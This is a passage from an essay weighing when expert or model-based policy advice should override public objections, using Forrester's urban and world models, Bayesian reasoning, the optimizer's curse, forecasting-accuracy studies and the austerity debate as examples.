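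His principle supports expert rule less than it may seem to, because competent people can be wrong. A jury that weighs the evidence carefully keeps its authority even if it convicts an innocent man. A town council that hears the case for demolishing slum housing, questions its assumptions and votes no has also decided competently, even if the forecast behind the proposal later proves right. Careful people will often reject counterintuitive policy claims at first, because the claims contradict what most people expect. Brennan could disqualify voters who refuse to look at the evidence or who vote out of prejudice, but the premise that voters make systematic errors is not enough to disqualify the rest.

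The principle also applies to experts. Brennan imagines a physician who asks a witch doctor for advice. The witch doctor burns some animal fat, throws in alphabet soup and reads the letters, which by chance spell the name of a drug. The physician who prescribes it does wrong even if it is the right drug, because the method was unreliable. If Fleisher was right that nothing supported Forrester's assumptions, a mayor who pulled down houses on the basis of the model would have exposed the tenants to the same kind of risk, even if the city had then prospered. And because Brennan requires each decision to be competent, Forrester's successes with companies would not have been enough to justify relying on his advice about cities.

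*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*, a reply to Brennan, also argues that restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent decision. It would instead place the main duty on political parties. If the parties are sound, voters can easily choose competently among them. For surprising policies, this means testing the advice before a party adopts it, which is more practical than testing the voters.

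### When a modeller would pass Raz's test

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, thought that knowing better can sometimes give one person authority over another. Under the normal justification thesis, which he proposed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), you normally have authority over other people if they would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them by following your directives than by working out for themselves what to do. In a 2006 article he added the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. For example, a woman's friend might choose a better husband for her than she would, but the friend still has no authority over whom she marries.

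On Raz's account, a legitimate directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons. Two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator are supposed to follow his ruling, not treat it as one more opinion. A modeller who passed this test would therefore have practical as well as epistemic authority.

Suppose a modeller and the residents of a district consider the same ten policy decisions. She picks the best policy for her own goals in eight of them, and the residents pick the best policy for theirs in six. If she shares their goals, they do better by following her, and she passes the test. Now suppose that she ranks jobs above living space while the residents rank space first, and that in three of her eight successes this leads her to a policy that is wrong by their standard. Assuming her two mistakes don't serve the residents either, following her now serves them in only five decisions,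 which is worse than deciding for themselves. She fails the test, although she still knows more than they do about what each policy will do.

A modeller could meet the test for timing traffic lights or releasing water from a reservoir, where residents agree on what they want and few of them care to choose themselves. Demolishing homes is a much harder case, because the tenants have a strong claim to a say and nobody in 1970 had a record of successful predictions about cities. If residents would choose as well after hearing the modeller's forecast as they would by following her orders, her advice is useful but she has no claim to be obeyed.

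On Raz's account, authority also varies from person to person. The Harlem official who had documented empty housing borough by borough may have known more about that part of the subject than he could have learned from any model. If so, he would have had no duty to follow a model on it. Governments cannot easily work this way, because they make one decision for everybody.

Under Raz's test, an adviser whose judgment really is better can have authority over people who reasonably doubt that it is, but under Estlund's she cannot. The two tests will often give different results when few people can check the advice, because the public may be unable to see the evidence that she is reliable. A government that relied on Raz's test would have to trust its own opinion of who the real experts were. It could avoid that by publishing the evidence, which would also go some way towards satisfying Estlund's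 test.

### Lafont on blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to handing political decisions to experts even when the experts are right. Deference means accepting a judgement because of who made it, without assessing the reasons, and in a complicated society everyone does it daily. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont argues against blind deference, in which people must obey political decisions made by someone they cannot control. A patient who trusts her surgeon can still ask for a second opinion or refuse the operation. A legislature that lets a central bank set interest rates can change the law that gave it this power. Citizens who must accept whatever a panel decides have no such remedy. In Lafont's view, they have stopped governing themselves, because nothing obliges the panel to make laws that citizens could accept on reflection.

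She also doubts that bypassing the public saves time. If most people think a policy is mistaken, they may evade it, obstruct it or vote for a party that promises to repeal it.

The strength of this argument depends on how much cooperation a policy needs. A change in bank reserve requirements can work even if hardly anyone has heard of it. Forrester's policy for the world economy is at the other extreme because it included halving the birth rate, which no panel could do without parents' agreement, except by force. This was the one case where he feared that persuasion would take too long, but orders would achieve little without it.

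Some decisions cannot wait for debate. If an engineer finds that a dam will fail tonight, the people below it should leave before they debate her calculations. Democracies allow for such cases by giving officials emergency powers in advance, limiting how long those powers last and holding inquiries afterwards. People then obey an order they cannot check at the time, but they keep control over who may give such orders and for how long, so their deference is not blind in Lafont's sense. This justification does not apply to an emergency that lasts for decades, as Forrester's did, because people have time to debate it.

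### Breyer, Sunstein and Kahan on the fear of risk

Risk regulation ought to be the easiest area in which to agree on goals, since everyone wants to prevent cancer. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a justice of the US Supreme Court, relied on this agreement in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He argued that the United States spent huge sums on tiny dangers while it neglected larger ones. One of his examples was a lawsuit over a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, where no children played because the site was a swamp. After the main clean-up, children could have eaten small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The remaining dispute was over whether to spend another $9.3 million burning the soil to raise that number to 245 days.

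Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which the public misjudges risks, Congress responds with rigid laws, and agencies fill gaps in the science with cautious assumptions. His remedy was a small corps of civil servants with experience in the health and environmental agencies, Congress and the White House budget office. The corps would have prestige and some insulation from politics, and it would compare risks across programmes and move effort to where it saved the most lives. This is close to the five-premise argument, though Congress would have had to create the corps and could have abolished it.

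The swamp is a good example for Breyer because it is hard to think of a goal that the extra $9.3 million would have served. But someone might still think that justice requires a polluter to restore the land completely, without being mistaken about the risk the soil posed to children.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the law professor Cass Sunstein traced public misjudgement of risk to mental shortcuts. People think a danger likely if examples come easily to mind, and they pay little attention to probability when an outcome is frightening enough. He wanted regulators to rely more on specialists and cost-benefit analysis. Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of the book, citing survey evidence that Americans' beliefs about danger follow their views of how society should be organised. People who favour equality and solidarity tend to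 fear guns in private hands, while those who favour hierarchy and self-reliance tend to fear that gun control will leave them defenceless. On their account, a regulator who overrules such fears as errors is often rejecting a view of the good society while describing the decision as technical.

Sunstein replied the same year in *Misfearing*. He accepted that culture shapes people's fears but thought it does so through ordinary error. People copy the beliefs of those around them, and their moral commitments distort their view of the facts, an effect he called normative bias. He concluded that a democratic government should respond to people's values, not their blunders.

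This principle is hard to fault, but someone has to distinguish the public's values from its mistakes. Suppose a regulator can spend the same money on a road programme that will save 12 drivers or a safety programme that will save 10 people who live beside a chemical plant, and the public prefers the plant programme. If people think it saves more lives, they are mistaken, and the regulator should tell them the figures. If they know the figures and still prefer it because the drivers chose their risk and the neighbours did not, they are expressing a value. Work by Kahan and his colleagues gives reason to expect that many people will reject the figures because they dislike what the figures imply. Sunstein is right that a false belief about the number of deaths is a poor basis for policy even when a moral commitment produced it. But those people may also hold the value, and correcting their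 arithmetic will not show whether they do.

Breyer's corps could do part of this work better than anyone else. It could establish the figures and report that the choice depends on how much more it matters to save someone from a risk that others imposed. The plant programme is better if such a life counts for more than 1.2 times a driver's, because 10 × 1.2 = 12, and the road programme is better if it counts for less. Knowing more about chemicals or traffic does not help anyone choose that number, and a corps insulated from the public would be badly placed to learn what the public thinks it should be.

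## How the claim explains away objections and early failures

Forrester expected good policies to contradict conventional wisdom, and he thought they may do harm at first. Both warnings could be accurate, but an official could use them to dismiss most of the evidence he gets in the first few years, namely complaints from the people affected and the early results. If he dismisses all of it, nothing he sees before the long-term results arrive can change his mind.

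### What an objection is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It treats belief as a matter of degree, as the textbook chapter *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* explains, so an official might think a policy has a 30 per cent chance of being good. If people would object equally often whether the policy was good or bad, an objection should leave the official's estimate at 30 per cent.

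Imagine 1,000 surprising proposals, of which 300 are good. If people object to 90 per cent of the good ones and 90 per cent of the bad ones, there are 270 objections to good proposals and 630 to bad ones. Of the 900 proposals that meet an objection, 270 are good, which is still 30 per cent. Now suppose that people object to 60 per cent of the good ones and 90 per cent of the bad ones. The chance that a proposal is good, once people have objected to it, is then:

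(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.22

The dispute is therefore over whether the objections are evidence against the policy. A modeller who tells the official to ignore the objectors is claiming that they would object just as often to a good policy as to a bad one. She may be right, but this is a factual claim, and she needs evidence for it.

Forrester claimed that people who find a sensitive point in a system usually push it the wrong way. If this were true, objections would count in a policy's favour. Suppose 30 per cent of proposals were good, and people objected to 90 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the bad ones. An objection would then raise the chance that a proposal was good from 30 to 39 per cent. An official who believed this would treat angry public meetings as evidence for his policy. He would need a long list of past cases to justify that, and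 Forrester offered only two.

Objections also differ in how much evidence they provide. Someone who says that it is mad to demolish homes during a housing shortage would probably say so whether or not the policy was good. A tenant who says that her neighbours came to be near relatives, and would have come anyway, disputes the assumption about why people move. She is in a position to know, and if she is right, the case for demolition is much weaker. The number of objectors matters less than it seems, because a thousand people who share one intuition provide little more evidence than one person who has it.

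An official who gives no weight to objections must also give none to approval. Suppose 300 of 1,000 proposals are good, and people object to 60 per cent of the good ones and 90 per cent of the bad ones. They would accept 120 good proposals and 70 bad ones, so their acceptance would raise the chance that a proposal is good from 30 to 63 per cent. If they objected to good and bad proposals at the same rate, their acceptance would leave the chance at 30 per cent. Yet Forrester said he was encouraged by support from the people closest to the problems of cities, who had lived through earlier failures. If their experience is a reason to give weight to their support, it is presumably also a reason to give weight to objections from people with the same experience.

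He could answer that his supporters had learned the model first. In that case, the objections to watch are those from people who still object after learning it. If people who understood the argument still opposed 30 per cent of good policies and 75 per cent of bad ones, their opposition would cut the chance that the policy is good to about 15 per cent.

### Warning people about the objection

The philosopher Endre Begby argues that an adviser can weaken an objection by announcing it beforehand. He calls this evidential preemption, and its usual form is "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". He argues that listeners who have reason to trust the adviser also have reason to trust that she has already taken q into account. He adds a Bayesian argument that, other things being equal, expected evidence should change people's beliefs less than surprising evidence.

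Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning only changes when the listener should take the objection into account. Suppose a modeller convinces the official that residents will object, and that people object at the rates of 60 and 90 per cent. He should lower the chance from 30 to 22 per cent as soon as she tells him. When the residents do object, he learns nothing new and stays at 22. His mistake would be to stay at 30 after the warning and then disregard the objections because he was expecting them, since he would never have counted them at all. (If she gives the same warning about every policy, it says nothing about this one, and the objections count in full when they arrive.)

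Butzer accepts that a listener may sometimes discount what others say. A person who has heard a constitutional law professor discuss a Supreme Court decision can reasonably give little weight to what people in a bar say about it. But his reason is that he already had good grounds to think the professor more reliable, and he could discount the people in the bar just as much if she had never mentioned them.

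Thomas Kelly, another of Begby's critics, imagines two equally qualified experts who disagree, each ready to warn you about the other, with a coin toss deciding whom you meet first. If the first expert's warning were itself a reason to discount the second, your opinion would depend on the coin toss. Begby agrees that the warning is no reason in this case, but thinks it can be one when the listener trusts one adviser and knows nothing about the other. This was roughly the position of an official who had heard of Forrester but not of James Hester, the MIT researcher whose results contradicted him. Butzer replies that even then the official has learned that an apparently credible person disagrees, and should take that into account at once.

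### Explaining critics instead of answering them

Some theories explain why people reject them. Sigmund Freud taught that everyone represses wishes and that patients resist having theirs uncovered. He said the same of his critics, whose resistance "finds it easy to disguise itself as an intellectual rejection". On this view, a critic's reasons were a symptom of that resistance. Some Marxists have likewise attributed criticism to the critic's class interests.

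Both examples appear in the work of the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman on how pseudosciences survive. Boudry's thesis *Here be Dragons* (2011), which includes their joint paper, defines an immunizing strategy as an argument from outside a belief system that makes the system more or less invulnerable to evidence and criticism. If the protection is part of the belief system itself, Boudry and Braeckman call it an epistemic defense mechanism. Freud's reply belongs to the second type, because his account of the mind predicts that critics will resist it.

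Forrester's theory has a similar feature. If people misjudge complex systems, they will also misjudge his proposals for changing them. A true theory of human error would have the same feature, so this does not make his theory false. Forrester also attributed the disagreement to a mistake in reasoning, which an outsider can look for, whereas Freud attributed it to a hidden motive that the critic could not disown. The activist website that reprints Forrester's account of his lectures comes closer to Freud. *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved* says that, when faced with proof that they are wrong, "people tend to go into denial and anger", although Forrester's audience had heard only a few hours' explanation of a model.

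Boudry follows the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos in accepting that scientists add assumptions to protect their central claims. He counts it as bad science when an added assumption does nothing except protect the theory. In the nineteenth century, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. This assumption protected Newton's theory, but astronomers also used it to work out where to look for the planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

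Forrester's explanation of public error could also limit which objections an adviser can dismiss. Suppose intuition fails because people learn it in simple systems, where causes are close to their effects. People should then judge a policy well when it acts quickly and nearby, as with a dangerous junction, and less well as the delay grows. An adviser who accepts this has to take objections to quick-acting policies seriously. She can also check whether people's judgment does get worse with longer delays. If she says that the public is wrong about junctions too, she is no longer relying on Forrester's explanation.

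### Showing the error separately

Experts often need to explain why people are wrong. A doctor may say that her patients believe antibiotics cure colds because they took them once and felt better within a week. This explanation is reasonable because she has separate evidence that antibiotics do not cure colds: viruses cause colds, antibiotics do not act on viruses, and people with colds recover in about a week without them. She uses the explanation to decide how to talk to her patients, not to prove that they are wrong.

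The argument goes wrong when it treats an explanation of people's opposition as proof that they are mistaken. An adviser who says that people oppose the policy because their intuition fails, and then cites their opposition as evidence of that failure, has given no evidence about the policy. True beliefs have causes too. *Vindicating Science*, a chapter on the social side of science, points out that people seldom wonder how anyone came to believe that the earth orbits the sun, and feel a need to explain only beliefs they find foolish. So explaining how the public formed its opinion can sound like a refutation even if the opinion is correct.

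Forrester had some separate evidence, because when he simulated people's own assumptions, the results usually surprised them. This gives an official some reason to discount objectors who accept the modeller's assumptions but expect a different result, though no reason to discount those who reject the assumptions, as the tenant with relatives in the district does.

The Harlem official in Forrester's lecture objected, "I come from Harlem and there's certainly not too much housing in Harlem." This could be checked against his own report on empty housing, which was enough to answer the objection without a theory of intuition (though empty buildings may be unfit to live in). He had also complained that Forrester was ignoring the conflict between black and white New Yorkers. He later withdrew this complaint, but vacancy figures could not have settled it.

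### Getting worse before getting better

With early failures, as with objections, the question is whether a bad result is more likely if the policy is bad. Suppose, using invented figures, that a city tries the 1,000 proposals in different districts and counts the jobs after two years.

| Result after two years | 300 good policies | 700 bad policies | Chance that the policy is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
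| No jobs lost | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Up to 5% of jobs lost | 210 | 280 | 43% |
| More than 5% lost | 30 | 280 | 10% |

If the modeller has said only that things will get worse first, the official can record only whether jobs fell. Jobs fell under 240 good policies and 560 bad ones, so the chance that the policy is good is still 30 per cent. If she has said that a good policy will reduce jobs by no more than 5 per cent, a fall within that limit raises the chance to 43 per cent and a larger one lowers it to 10 per cent.

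The first row also shows that even if good policies often hurt at first, policies that hurt at first may not often be good. In the example, 80 per cent of good policies and 80 per cent of bad ones cause early job losses.

He distrusted early successes as well. In one run of his world model, the normal birth rate halves in 1970 and the normal rate of investment rises by a fifth. The quality of life then improves for 30 years before pollution causes a crisis. If the model is right, three decades of good results would be little evidence that a policy works. But if someone dismisses early gains from other people's policies and early losses from her own, no early result can count against her opinion.

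Forrester described how a government, seeing a problem grow, redoubles the remedy that is making it worse, because nobody can see how the remedy does so. The same could happen with his own policies if a city took every bad year as the temporary harm of a good policy.

An open-ended delay resembles another of Boudry's examples. Freud held that an unseen quantity of sexual energy determined whether a repressed wish would make someone ill, but he admitted that he could estimate it only after the illness appeared. Similarly, if an adviser never says how long the bad period will last, people can tell it is over only once things have improved.

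### Fixing the conditions in advance

A counterintuitive claim stays testable if its author states, before the policy starts, how large the early loss will be, when it will end, and what result would count as failure. For example, the toy district from the first section has 125 dwellings, 80 jobs and 100 poor households. Demolishing 25 dwellings leaves 100, and if no employer has arrived yet, households move away until about 89 remain (100/89 × 80/89 ≈ 1). An early loss of about 11 households therefore fits the theory, but a loss of 30 does not.

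The end date has to be based on the cause of the recovery in the theory, which here is employers building on the cleared land, so the modeller might promise 121 jobs within five years. She could set the threshold for failure at any number below 100 jobs, because with 100 dwellings and fewer than 100 jobs the district would settle at fewer households than it had at the start. A critic who thinks crime or poor transport keeps employers away, rather than a lack of land, expects about 80 jobs. The official can therefore use the job count in year five to help judge who is right, but not the early departures, since both expect people to leave when their homes disappear.

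Setting a date for judging a policy is little use unless everyone also agrees on what should have happened by then. According to Boudry, when Christ did not visibly return in 1873–74 as the movement now known as Jehovah's Witnesses had predicted, believers held that he had come as an invisible spirit. A modeller whose prediction fails could similarly say in year five that residents are more hopeful, or that the district would have declined further without her policy. The last claim might be true, but to use it fairly she has to name a similar district for comparison at the start, so that the effects of a national recession or boom are not attributed to her policy.

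Modellers have their own reasons to accept such conditions. *All Models Are Wrong* (2002), a published acceptance lecture for the System Dynamics Society's Jay W. Forrester Award, counts humility about the limits of our knowledge among the most important and difficult lessons of systems thinking. A modeller who believes this should be able to say what would show that her model is wrong in a way that matters.

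Fixed conditions will sometimes end a good policy. Suppose that, among the 490 proposals in the table that cut jobs by up to 5 per cent, 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones recover by the agreed date. A policy that meets the date then has a 75 per cent chance of being good, up from 43 per cent, while one that misses it has a 16 per cent chance. A city that stopped every policy that missed the date would end 42 good ones and 224 bad ones. If stopping a good policy does far more harm than continuing a bad one, the city should agree on a later date at the outset.

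## How often surprising recommendations turn out right

The examples in the previous section used an invented figure, 30 per cent, for the share of surprising proposals that are good. An official judging a real proposal needs some idea of the true share, and of how well models and experts can tell good policies from bad.

Suppose a modeller simulates 100 policies that contradict intuition, of which 10 are better than what the city does now. Her model favours 80 per cent of the good policies and 20 per cent of the bad ones, so she recommends 8 good policies and 18 bad ones. Only 31 per cent of her recommendations are right, even though the model gave the correct result for 80 of the 100 policies, because bad policies outnumber good ones by nine to one. If the model favoured only 5 per cent of the bad policies, she would recommend four or five of them, and 64 per cent of her recommendations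 would be right.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting shares, always assuming that the model catches 80 per cent of the good policies.

| Share of surprising policies that are good | Recommendations that are right, with 20% false approvals | Recommendations that are right, with 5% false approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% |

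Approving more of the good policies helps much less than approving fewer of the bad ones. If 10 of 100 policies are good and a model approves 20 per cent of the bad ones, approving all 10 good policies instead of 8 would raise the share of its recommendations that are right only from 31 to 36 per cent.

Forrester thought intuitive remedies in complex systems are wrong most of the time, which implies a high starting share of correct surprising recommendations. But the public can be wrong most of the time while each alternative is wrong even more often. Suppose a city has ten options for a poor district, and the public's favourite is the best one in 30 per cent of such cases. If the remaining 70 per cent is spread evenly over the other nine options, each has a less than 8 per cent chance of being best. The public's choice is therefore the most likely to be right until somebody produces evidence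 for a specific alternative.

### Picking the highest score

Even if a recommended policy is good, it will probably be less good than the model predicts. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when a model's estimates are right on average, because a policy is more likely to rank first if the model overestimated its benefits.

If a model scores three equally good policies with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score overstates that policy's value by 0.85 standard errors on average, where a standard error is the typical size of the model's mistake. The average overstatement is 1.54 standard errors with 10 policies and about 2.5 with 100. For example, if a model's forecasts of new jobs are typically off by 200 and it simulates 100 policies that would create no jobs, the highest forecast will be about 500 jobs on average.

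Ben-Haim (2019) gives the short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the policy that is really best. The estimate for the really best policy is correct on average. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best policy, and no policy is worth more than that.

The overstatement shrinks when the options differ in true value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If the true values of three policies lie one standard error apart, a modeller picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the winning score is still too high by 0.54 standard errors on average. The original paper gave 0.22, but a consultant found an error in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures.

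If all the estimates are equally reliable, the policy with the highest estimated benefit is still the best choice, but the size of that benefit is misleading. This matters when the harm is certain, as it is for a family whose home the city demolishes. When some estimates are less reliable than others, the ranking can also be wrong. The blogger titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you* that a more uncertain option can outrank a better one because its errors are larger. Policies that contradict experience have often been tried in few places, so their estimates are likely to be among the least reliable. A ranking by estimated benefit will then favour strange policies even if the model has no bias towards them.

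Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what people already believed about policies of that kind, giving less weight to noisier estimates. Suppose a familiar policy is estimated to add 150 jobs, with a standard error of 100, and an unfamiliar one 450 jobs, with a standard error of 300. If past policies have mostly had effects within about 100 jobs of zero, the familiar estimate gets a weight of 100² ÷ (100² + 100²) = 0.5 and the unfamiliar one 100² ÷ (100² + 300²) = 0.1. The expected gains are then 75 and 45 jobs, so the familiar policy is the better choice.

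Ben-Haim asks where such prior beliefs should come from. If the official thinks effects typically range up to 300 jobs either way, the same calculation gives 135 jobs for the familiar policy and 225 for the unfamiliar one. Someone who distrusts past experience, as Forrester did, will choose the wider range and get the surprising answer.

Ben-Haim's alternative is to decide on the worst acceptable result and choose the policy whose estimate can be off by the most standard errors before the result falls below it. If the city cannot accept losing more than 100 jobs, the familiar policy has a margin of 250 jobs, or 2.5 standard errors, and the unfamiliar one has a margin of 550 jobs, or about 1.8, so the familiar policy is safer. If the city needs at least 50 new jobs to avoid bankruptcy, the margins are 1.0 and 1.3 standard errors, and the unfamiliar policy is safer. This method requires no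 prior beliefs about policies, but someone must judge which losses are tolerable, and residents are better placed than modellers to do that.

The optimizer's curse is worse when more policies are compared. A computer can simulate 1,000 policies as easily as ten, and if all 1,000 are equally good, the top score is too high by about 3.2 standard errors. According to Wood, Forrester kept adjusting his model until it gave the result he wanted, so an official judging his recommendation would have needed to know how many policies he tried. Policies tested in one model share many assumptions, and Smith and Winkler point out that shared errors reduce the effect. But if a shared assumption is wrong, such as how strongly cleared land attracts employers, every estimate that depends on it is wrong in the same direction, and comparing the policies will not reveal the error.

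### Experts in forecasting contests

Nobody has a list of surprising policies that shows which ones worked. But there are good records of how accurate expert forecasts have been, and these bear on the premise that experts make fewer errors than the public.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the longest of these studies, over almost 20 years. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on questions such as whether a government would lose power or a country's economy would grow faster. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, describes the method. Experts usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes by how likely each seemed. Tetlock then checked whether events the experts had called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time, and whether the experts gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what did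 not.

The experts averaged 12 years' experience and most had doctorates, but they did barely better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. They were no more accurate in their own field than outside it. They easily outperformed a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but did worse than a simple rule anyone could apply, which was to predict that recent trends would continue. More elaborate statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

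Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions were hard and excluded the foolish answers that expert knowledge rules out, such as growth of a million per cent. He is right that this makes experts look worse than they would in ordinary conversation. But policy disputes are mostly about hard questions, and the trend rule was tested on the same questions as the experts.

The better experts differed from the rest in how they thought. Tetlock called people who interpret everything through one big idea hedgehogs and people who draw on many smaller ideas foxes. Foxes were more accurate. When events surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59 per cent of the amount Bayes' rule required, against 19 per cent for hedgehogs. Someone with a general theory of why intuition fails looks more like a hedgehog, which is a reason for caution about their forecasts, though Tetlock's results are averages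 and may not hold for any one person. Hedgehogs did nearly as well as foxes once Tetlock averaged their forecasts, because their extreme mistakes cancelled out, so a city that has to rely on people with grand theories should consult several who disagree.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, warn against reading the early study as proof that prediction is hopeless, because its experts were anonymous and had little to gain from accuracy. From 2011 to 2013 the US intelligence community sponsored a tournament with more than 200 questions. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers, trained them to avoid common errors, put them into groups and combined their forecasts statistically. Its best method was on the right side of 50 per cent for 86 per cent of daily forecasts. The most accurate 2 per cent of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters,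 were just as accurate the following year, so they had not just been lucky. Accuracy is therefore a skill that people can identify and improve, but the project identified it by scoring forecasts, for which professional standing would have been a poor substitute.

*Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) covers subjects closer to those on which governments take advice. The researchers gave social scientists several years of monthly US data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and asked them to forecast the next year. Eighty-six teams took part in the first round, which began in May 2020, and 120 in a second round six months later. For comparison, 802 members of the public made the same forecasts in the first round, and the researchers ran three simple statistical methods,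 such as extending a straight line.

On average, the social scientists did no better than the public. They were significantly more accurate on four of the 12 measures and about equal on the rest. They beat all three statistical methods on only one measure in the first round and on five in the second. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, which may explain some of this, though it also affected the public's forecasts and the statistical methods.

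Among the scientists, teams that had published on the subject did better. So did teams that used past data, compared with the roughly half that relied on theory or intuition alone, and teams that used simple models rather than complicated ones. These results fit poorly with Forrester's opinion that a model's structure matters much more than its numbers, though the teams had to extend a trend, while he claimed to know what would happen when somebody interfered with one.

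### The world model after fifty years

In the basic run of Forrester's world model, published in 1971, quality of life peaks in the 1950s and falls enough by 2020 to stop population growth. Neither happened. The population was still rising in 2020, and life expectancy was more than 15 years higher than in 1970. According to *Magical systems thinking*, an essay in Works in Progress, world output is about five times what it was in 1970 after inflation, and the death rate from air pollution fell from 185 per 100,000 people in 1990 to 100 in 2021.

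The essay goes too far when it concludes that none of this should have been possible under the model. In the run where technology saves resources, population does not peak until about 2030, so that run has not yet failed. Forrester published several futures with different dates, and a former student replied to the essay that Forrester never taught anyone to treat the output as a precise forecast.

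In *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), Brian Hayes answers that defence. He translated all 150 equations of World3 into a modern programming language. World3 is the successor to Forrester's model, which his former student Dennis Meadows and colleagues built for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Hayes noted that more than 400 of its constants and starting values must come from real-world knowledge, and that nobody had analysed the errors in them statistically. He accepted that growth has limits, but thought it inconsistent to say that the graphs are not predictions while recommending, as Forrester did to Congress, that the world cut investment in industry and food production. Allen (1975), a RAND researcher, had similarly concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* that Forrester and Meadows overstated their model's fitness as a policy tool.

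World3 appears to have a better record. Turner (2008) compared its scenarios with data for 1970–2000 and found a good match with the "standard run", in which growth continues until resource shortages cause a collapse. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the model's settings to fit 50 years of data. This reduced the overall gap between model and data by 18 per cent, but the new run still ended in collapse, a few years later and from a higher peak.

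This is weaker support than it sounds, because the scenarios resemble one another until the collapse begins. Gaya Herrington's 2021 comparison found that two of them matched the data best. In one, pollution causes a collapse. In the other, technology keeps industry and food production growing and postpones any collapse to the end of the century. If both fit the data equally well, the fit cannot help anyone choose between them. Nebel and colleagues also started their search from a scenario that ends in collapse, and their new settings doubled the model's error on human welfare. They used carbon dioxide to represent all pollution, but carbon dioxide has risen steadily while deaths from dirty air have fallen.

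Forrester's advice to cut investment and food production depended on conditions soon getting worse without it. Over the next 50 years, billions of people in Asia and elsewhere became much richer instead. A crisis may still come, especially from climate change, but a government that had taken his advice in 1970 would have imposed hardship immediately to avoid a decline that did not come when his basic run projected.

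### Cutting spending to raise growth

After the financial crisis of 2008, European governments had large deficits, and some economists argued that cutting public spending could raise growth even in the short run, an idea known as expansionary austerity. Most textbooks taught the opposite, because one person's spending is another's income. These economists reasoned that households spend more now if they expect lower taxes later, and that investors lend at lower interest rates to a government they trust to repay.

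Whether this claim is counterintuitive depends on the listener. Many voters compare a government to a household and think it should spend less when money is short, so they find the textbook view surprising instead. Each camp could have accused the public of applying lessons from simple systems to a complex one, so the accusation could not show which camp was right.

The Harvard economist Alberto Alesina and Silvia Ardagna provided the best-known evidence in *Large Changes in Fiscal Policy* (2010). They found 107 years in rich countries from 1970 to 2007 when a government sharply cut its deficit, after adjusting for the business cycle. They classed 26 of these as expansionary, and in those cases governments had mostly cut spending and hardly raised taxes.

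Alesina and Ardagna classed 26 of the 107 cases, or 24 per cent, as expansionary. A case qualified if the country's growth, compared with that of the largest economies, was in the top quarter of all the cases, so about a quarter would have qualified even if every cut had reduced growth. Their method could therefore show how the better cases differed from the worse ones, but not how often spending cuts raise growth.

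Alesina presented his argument to European finance ministers in Madrid in April 2010. In June Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the European Central Bank, told an Italian newspaper that it was incorrect to think austerity could cause stagnation. Governments also had other reasons for the cuts. Greece, for example, could no longer borrow at a rate it could afford. Many ministers wanted or needed to make cuts anyway, and the claim allowed them to present the cuts as painless. Forrester's argument had suited the Nixon administration in much the same way.

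The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published contrary estimates that October. Its economists suspected that Alesina's measure of deficit reduction was misleading. When share prices boom, tax revenue rises and the deficit falls without any cuts, so good years can look like successful austerity. They instead read budget documents to find cases where governments had acted to reduce the deficit. In those cases, a reduction worth 1 per cent of national output typically lowered output by about 0.5 per cent within two years and raised unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. In 2013 Olivier Blanchard, the IMF's chief economist, and Daniel Leigh reported that early in the crisis, European countries planning larger cuts had grown less than forecasters expected, and that the IMF's own forecasters had underestimated the harm.

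Alesina changed his method but kept part of his conclusion. *Austerity* (2019), which he wrote with Carlo Favero and Francesco Giavazzi, used budget documents to study nearly 200 plans in 16 countries. It found that plans based on tax rises caused deep recessions, with output about 2 per cent lower for every 1 per cent of output raised in tax. Plans based on spending cuts lowered output by about half a per cent on average, and the loss lasted less than two years. The book still described some cases in which growth rose. The IMF had also found that spending cuts did less damage than tax rises, partly because central banks cut interest rates more after spending cuts.

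The more modest claim that spending cuts hurt the economy less than tax rises has held up fairly well, but the surprising claim that cuts usually raise growth has not. By 2019 Alesina's own averages contradicted it. Ministers in 2010 needed evidence about countries in a slump, with interest rates near zero and trading partners making cuts at the same time. But the favourite examples, Denmark and Ireland in the 1980s, had interest rates that could fall a long way and neighbours that were growing.

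### AI forecasters and the effects of policies

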